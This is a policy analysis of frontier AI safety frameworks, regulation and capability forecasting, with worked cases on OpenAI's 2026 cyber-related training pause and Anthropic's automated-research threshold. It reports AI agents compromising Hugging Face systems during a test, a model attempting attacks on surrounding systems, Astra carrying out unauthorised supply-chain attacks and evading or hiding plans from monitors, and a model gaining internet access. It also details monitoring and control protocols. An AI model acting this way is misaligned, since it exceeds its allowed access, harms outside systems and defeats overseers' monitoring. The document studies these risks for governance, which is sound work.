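The earlier scaling-law example shows how this might work. A model trained with a hundred times the compute of the smallest one should reach a loss of 2.21 and find about 23% of the flaws in a set of test programs. To allow for error, the company might choose the category for a model that finds 35%. If the loss then fell to 2.11 during training, which the company had expected only with ten times more compute, the whole margin would be gone. Staff would have good reason to stop training and choose a higher category. They would also have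 to test saved versions of the model, because loss alone can fail to reveal an unexpected skill.

Google does not appear to have adopted the process in this form. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework has no risk category based on projected performance and no step that compares training results with a prediction. Parts of the idea remain in the alert thresholds. Google's staff may still make such projections, but the framework does not tie any decisions to them.

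The burden of proof has also changed. Under the process proposed in 2023, a model would have kept its strong safeguards until someone produced evidence for relaxing them. Now, if Google's assessment finds a model below every threshold, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release. As a result, weak testing could leave a dangerous model without those safeguards.

### What Google's rules bind

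Google must complete a full assessment of a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release. It can skip the assessment for a small trial with trusted testers if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk. Staff also examine some versions earlier, usually after a round of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level with safeguards such as monitoring, user verification and training the model to refuse. But the framework requires this "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development." Google could therefore keep training a model that had reached its Critical cyber level, and let employees use it, without these safeguards.

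It has to protect the weights adequately at those stages. Google recommends a security level for each Critical threshold but can accept a lower one, for example if it matches what other companies provide for similar models.

The exemption exists because criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach, and Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with its own employees. This makes sense if the danger is criminals using the model, but less sense if a model can do damage without a malicious user, as Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's hacking exercise.

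Google partly addresses this problem with separate rules for models that reach its thresholds for automated research, or for stealth and awareness of their situation. These models need safeguards for high-risk internal work, such as building Google's security systems or automating AI research, but not for further development. A model with Critical hacking skills that stayed below the research and stealth thresholds would need no deployment safeguards inside the company.

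When Google decides on a release, it may also consider what other companies already offer. If an equally capable public model has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. Each release may add little risk by itself, but if every developer reasons this way, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

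### Anthropic's roadmap, reports and conditional delays

Anthropic uses foresight most clearly in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. To prepare for models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers. It also wants to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. Another goal is an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower goals just because it missed them.

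Anthropic's risk reports feed more directly into decisions. Staff draft a report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with its plans for development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which means arguing that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies already create.

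In each report, Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to start using internal models since the last report still seem reasonable given what it has learned. This could show whether its expectations were right, though the company is judging itself.

The reports can be six months apart. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about threefold in six months, so a report could describe much weaker models than those in use when the next one is published. Anthropic partly addresses this by analyzing individual models separately. For an internal model, the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that the risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater, and by then staff may have been using the model for some time.

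Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both concern what it calls highly capable models, meaning models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
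- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic worries about most, a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. That situation is also likely. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find. A dangerous biological ability would not by itself trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but has not promised to.

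### The dispute over the dropped pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language in version 3.0.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If Anthropic paused development to build safeguards while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted that this situation had not arisen yet.

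A second argument concerned honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Without those consequences, the company might describe the risk more candidly.

The collective action argument is strongest if competitors would carry on regardless, but they might not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a real pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. A risk report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but defended going ahead would probably not have the same effect.

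Critics objected first to the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) writes that many people had relied on it when making important decisions. He reads the new policy as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. He also objects that Anthropic recommends measures for the whole industry because it thinks safety requires them, but does not promise to follow them itself.

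Mowshowitz cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic fails to meet its own recommendations, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, included the change in a list of decisions that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic is. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety or on principle, including the delay to Mythos and very strict filters on biology. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices, but weaker evidence about whether it would stop if a competitor were about to overtake it.

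Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They argue that the old promise was weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

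Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for playing down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer other measures, which they think was best. They value the risk reports because no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it was going ahead, including with models used only internally. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

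They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. Anthropic also largely assesses its own work. They suggest easy promises Anthropic could still have made, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

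Anthropic could also have promised a short pause of fixed length. This would have been far less of a burden than an open-ended pause, and outsiders could easily have checked it. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone a training run by at least six weeks, without waiting for competitors to do the same, suggests that it could have kept such a promise.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a forecast. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers define tiers of risk and estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution,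 and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce its mandatory duties from August 2026. Developers send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may be unable to check how accurate the forecast dates are.

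California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require companies to predict when they will reach their next capability threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a very large harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, and how they review the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

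Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, its requirements are similar to those of California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Laws of this kind depend on what developers write in their frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company may prepare one document for the law and another that reflects what it intends. Companies can reply that a legal document needs narrower wording because mistakes bring penalties, but that would leave their stricter promises unenforceable.

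Stronger rules were under discussion in late 2026. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from California's governor that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model and limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. None was law yet, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December.

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power would help little with foresight, because forecasts are most useful before a danger is imminent.

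### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of whether outsiders can check a company's judgement. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally.

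METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

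METR's reasons matter for planning. If a model is safe because its training worked, the same training may also help with its successor. If it is safe because it lacks certain abilities, the safety argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic then needs to forecast when the argument will fail and have better methods ready by then, since METR doubts that current methods would detect the change.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other outsiders can't see those examples, so they have to rely on METR's judgment of how serious they are. Without METR's review, outsiders would probably have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

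Anthropic's policy gives formal reviewers collective access to the whole report, except material that Anthropic withholds for legal reasons, and lets them publish their disagreements. It requires a formal review only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Even a reviewer with full access may depend on the evidence that Anthropic chose to collect.

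Reviews can also arrive too late to affect a decision. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version in response, which suggests that outside criticism can improve a report. But by May, customers had been using Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model that section covered, for about three months.

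### Amodei's pacing proposal

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. On 30 November he published a second essay with five principles for a law covering frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
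- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
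- Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

Of these proposals, a law requiring every frontier developer to assess a model before training it would add most to the role of forecasting. Nobody can test a model before training begins, so the assessment would have to rely on projected performance. Google DeepMind's idea from 2023 would be one way to do this. Regulators could also stop a training run at the planning stage, when stopping costs least.

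The waiting period would limit how quickly new generations of models could follow one another. If each generation needs help from the previous one, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the AI works. Today this might slow companies only a little, because they could keep working with older models in the meantime. The limit would matter more as AI shortened the rest of the work. For example, a 90-day wait lengthens a six-month cycle by half but quadruples a one-month cycle.

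Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before each new model helps to build the next, which would allow about 26 generations a year. The wait is mainly useful for giving researchers time to study the new model. Mynavi News reports that models Anthropic considers safe for internal use can still do security and safety research during the wait.

A law would have to define "much more capable"; otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Amodei also left the values of the capability thresholds to a qualified agency, which would face the same measurement problems as the companies, probably with less access to the companies' data.

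Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. They include moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. If the delays or the waiting period turn out to be expensive, Anthropic can drop them, which is one reason Amodei wants the rules to apply to everyone. Such rules are becoming more urgent. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's November report, which found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

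Some critics want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. Federal legislation had largely stalled when Amodei wrote his essay. Stanton expected the outlook to change when Democrats took control of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

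Mowshowitz supports much of the proposal but doubts it would be strict enough. He can't see how a law could specify a risk assessment that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He also says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

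## OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026 as a worked case

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. A test of its AI agents had ended in a security incident, and an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had defined that threshold well in advance, but it had not settled which safeguards a Critical model would need. A year earlier it had prepared for a lower threshold, in biology, with much less disruption.

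### Biology in June 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its upcoming models would reach the High level in biology, at which a model can help people with basic training make known biological threats. It gave no date or probability. Its models at the time, including o3, were still below that level.

OpenAI was training its models to explain biology in general terms while holding back detailed laboratory instructions. Filters blocked suspicious answers and passed them to automated reviewers, then to people if necessary. For red-teaming, the company paired biologists with people skilled at breaking safeguards, because biologists rarely know how to attack a model and safeguard-breakers often can't judge whether an answer about viruses is dangerous.

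OpenAI had already put early versions of these safeguards into o3 and other models that didn't strictly need them, which let it fix technical faults and problems in human review while mistakes were less dangerous. OpenAI told Axios that the safeguards would need "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm and chose the classification as a precaution. That makes the forecast hard to score, since OpenAI both made it and decided when it had come true. But the precaution was fairly easy to take because most of the safeguards were already running.

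OpenAI did much the same for the High level in cybersecurity. In December 2025 it was planning as though new models could reach that level, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

### The sequence in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | During a cyber test, OpenAI's agents compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
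| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that expert assessments and a few days of tests had led to the announcement of 7 August. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra unless it met stricter security controls.

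The statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a broader slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, or RL, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score.) Many other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

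OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

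OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would take roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). If the monitored models use 1,000 chips, the monitoring takes about 200 more. That is a large amount, but it is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power.

### Whether the threshold caused the pause

OpenAI's two-week pause appears to have begun before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, and if it was over by then, it had started by 4 August. In September, OpenAI wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training systems. Fortune instead linked the pause to Astra's rating, noting that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development at the Critical level.

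The incident therefore probably started the pause, and the test results gave OpenAI another reason to hold back the largest run. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it evidently saw a wider problem. It was responding to what its agents had done and how well an existing model had performed, rather than to a forecast.

### What the framework had and had not prepared

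Earlier foresight still helped, because OpenAI had defined Critical in advance and staff could compare Astra's results with that definition. The framework also required safeguards during the development of Critical models, even those the company never planned to release. Without that rule, OpenAI could have put off dealing with a model it hadn't released.

The 2025 framework even described a danger close to what happened in July. It warned that models able to get past monitoring or sandboxes (closed environments meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside them) could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. Yet before the incident, the company's monitoring did not cover all training and test runs in which models used tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied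 them to its own test.

The framework contained almost no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had published examples of protections for the High level and ways to test them. At the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not publish the update in the almost 16 months between that version and the announcement about Astra.

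*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay from April 2025, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also criticized the new version for hardly mentioning forecasting, whereas the old one had suggested that OpenAI would predict when models were nearing a threshold and prepare safeguards in time.

Whether OpenAI kept to the rule in August depends on how one reads it. The company did not halt all work on Astra on 7 August, but it had not yet decided that the model was Critical. By the time it did, on 1 September, it considered the safeguards sufficient. A stricter reader could object that OpenAI should have treated the model as Critical while it couldn't rule that level out, as it had done with the High level in biology. The framework partly covers this uncertain period. It requires staff to start work on safeguards once a model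 seems likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards during development for models forecast to reach Critical. But it doesn't specify whether development must halt before the rating is settled, and OpenAI itself decided when its new controls were good enough.

In its August statement, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. The new approach requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, whereas much of the old one focused on checks before release.

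### How good the evidence for Critical was

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. ExploitBench, a standard benchmark for exploiting known flaws, was of limited use for judging this. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model may have seen some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that.

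OpenAI's experts therefore gave Astra real software and watched without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, though that version turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and gained full control of it within 12 hours.

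These results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security company Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. So in September, one could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was rating Astra too high.

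Later evidence makes that less likely. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Zero Energy was hardened, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in every completed run, doing original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

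AISI concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models. An attack on a real company could be considerably harder, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Still, progress had been very fast. AISI first saw a model complete The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated corporate network, in April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

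### The release and what followed

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying that it might be Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got access first, and that paying users and developers would follow within days. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, most users could get help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not with building attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

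The safeguards against the model itself were less certain. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had built its test around one kind of failure, and a model can improve on that kind while getting worse on others.

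Monitoring also became less reliable just as OpenAI began to depend on it more. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

The new controls soon failed to isolate a model completely. On 20 September a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI, which by then had more practice at stopping, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

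OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December. It wrote in late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was still working on a framework for its new practices, which include safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

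Reactions to the slowdown were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent behaviour that might require such a pause, and noted that neither company was stopping. According to InfoCom, OpenAI later cited the pause as a sacrifice it had made without knowing whether its competitors applied similar standards. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the company put growth ahead of safety.

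That month OpenAI also agreed to let four outside groups study its systems, with METR examining alignment and monitoring in its largest RL run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but says they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR's work may help outsiders judge the new controls, but it comes too late to affect the decision to restart training in August.

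### Preparing a response along with the threshold

The practical lesson is that a developer should write down its response to a threshold when it sets the threshold. For a Critical cyber model, OpenAI could have specified which training runs it would stop, how it would isolate the others, what evidence it would need to restart the stopped runs, and who would check that evidence. It could then have tested the controls on weaker models. It had about six months between its first High cyber model and the warning about Astra, and the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April was a further sign that time was short.

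The biology case supports this. OpenAI had tested its safeguards on models below the High level, so it could treat ChatGPT agent as High without stopping training. But biology was also easier, because the main task was to stop customers from getting dangerous help, and filters can do much of that without changing how the company trains its models. At the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to protect its own research systems from the model, which meant rebuilding systems that its researchers used every day.

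Even a complete plan for Critical models might not have prevented the July incident, because Astra was not involved and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model as Critical. Some of the controls were needed well below the Critical threshold, which is a reason to attach them to an alert threshold instead.

OpenAI is now starting work earlier on the Critical level in biology, which concerns new threats rather than known ones. It has brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for a two-day workshop, is developing four detailed scenarios and has drawn up a longer list of possible safeguards. It has also set provisional warning scores on four tests, and Astra scored below all of them. On one, which involves predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, against a warning score of 0.60. Two more rises of that size would bring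 a model to the warning score. OpenAI has not yet published the safeguards it would require at that point.

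## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research as a worked case

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns how fast its models improve, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerned what one model could do to other people's computers. Crossing Anthropic's threshold therefore affects every other forecast the company makes. Suppose a team extends past trends and expects a dangerous biological capability in 24 months. If AI doubles the rate of progress, the capability arrives in 12 months, and a safeguard that takes 18 months to build will be six months late. Safety margins chosen for the old rate will also be too narrow, because models improve twice as much between assessments. Anthropic similarly says it watches AI research because automating it could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

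### Two ways to meet the threshold

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic worries about automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now it assesses only AI research, which probably suits AI systems' current strengths and is easier to measure.

One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $5 billion would count.

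The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- **Rate:** Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- **Baseline:** The new rate is double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- **Cause:** It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

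The words "or expects" mean that a forecast alone can satisfy the rate condition. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full year of fast progress before it acts.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a company that triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms every year, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. To double that rate, the company has to fit two years of growth into one. Each year's growth multiplies the last, so effective compute would then grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 a year, rather than 18.

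The example also shows how much AI would have to contribute. AI researchers can't quickly build more chip factories. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year (81 ÷ 3). That is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3), so in this example, doubling overall progress requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, the part that researchers control most directly.

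A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and still be well below the threshold. The February version of the policy was unclear about this. It referred to compressing two years of progress from the period 2018–2024 into one, which some readers could have taken to mean doubling researchers' output. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

Anthropic used to have a lower threshold too, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.4 no longer includes the threshold.

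### What Anthropic believed in August

In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR found two problems with the company's argument about automated research. Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic addressed the second problem in its August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. Claude was already writing a large majority of the code that staff added to Anthropic's main software.

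### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic let METR staff examine internal data and carry out about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, amounts of code, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

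The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR concluded, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. If the old trend put a capability 24 months away, the lower figure would leave about 18 months and the higher one would leave eight. A company that needs a year to build its safeguards would be in time at the lower figure and four months late at the higher one.

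The unreleased models affect the estimate. The Indian Express reports that three recent ones finished training between July and October. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document it published about the model's tests and safety, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 without the newest results, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Outsiders who see only released models will therefore notice a change in the trend later than the company does.

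### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR was confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but its compute use was not growing any faster than before. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

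In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, goes through the public part of the reasoning. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones.) Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with Claude having contributed, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Researchers described promising ideas they had found only because they could give Claude ten at once and see which worked.

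These reasons make AI a likely cause, but they don't establish the 80% figure. A match in timing is weak evidence when a company changes many things in the same year, and the researchers were judging a tool their own employer sells. Most of the support for the figure must be in the part Anthropic redacted.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are even less useful. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

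Suppose half of a research project's time is spent on people's work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, the project still takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, or about 54%, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if people's work took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

People have argued about such self-reports since an earlier claim that Mythos made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the claim to mean that AI was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who wrote it, thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful.

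Measures of output have problems too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but AI agents may well write longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

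### How far the result departed from expectations

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and AI progress depends heavily on growing amounts of compute, so the team thought a clear speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

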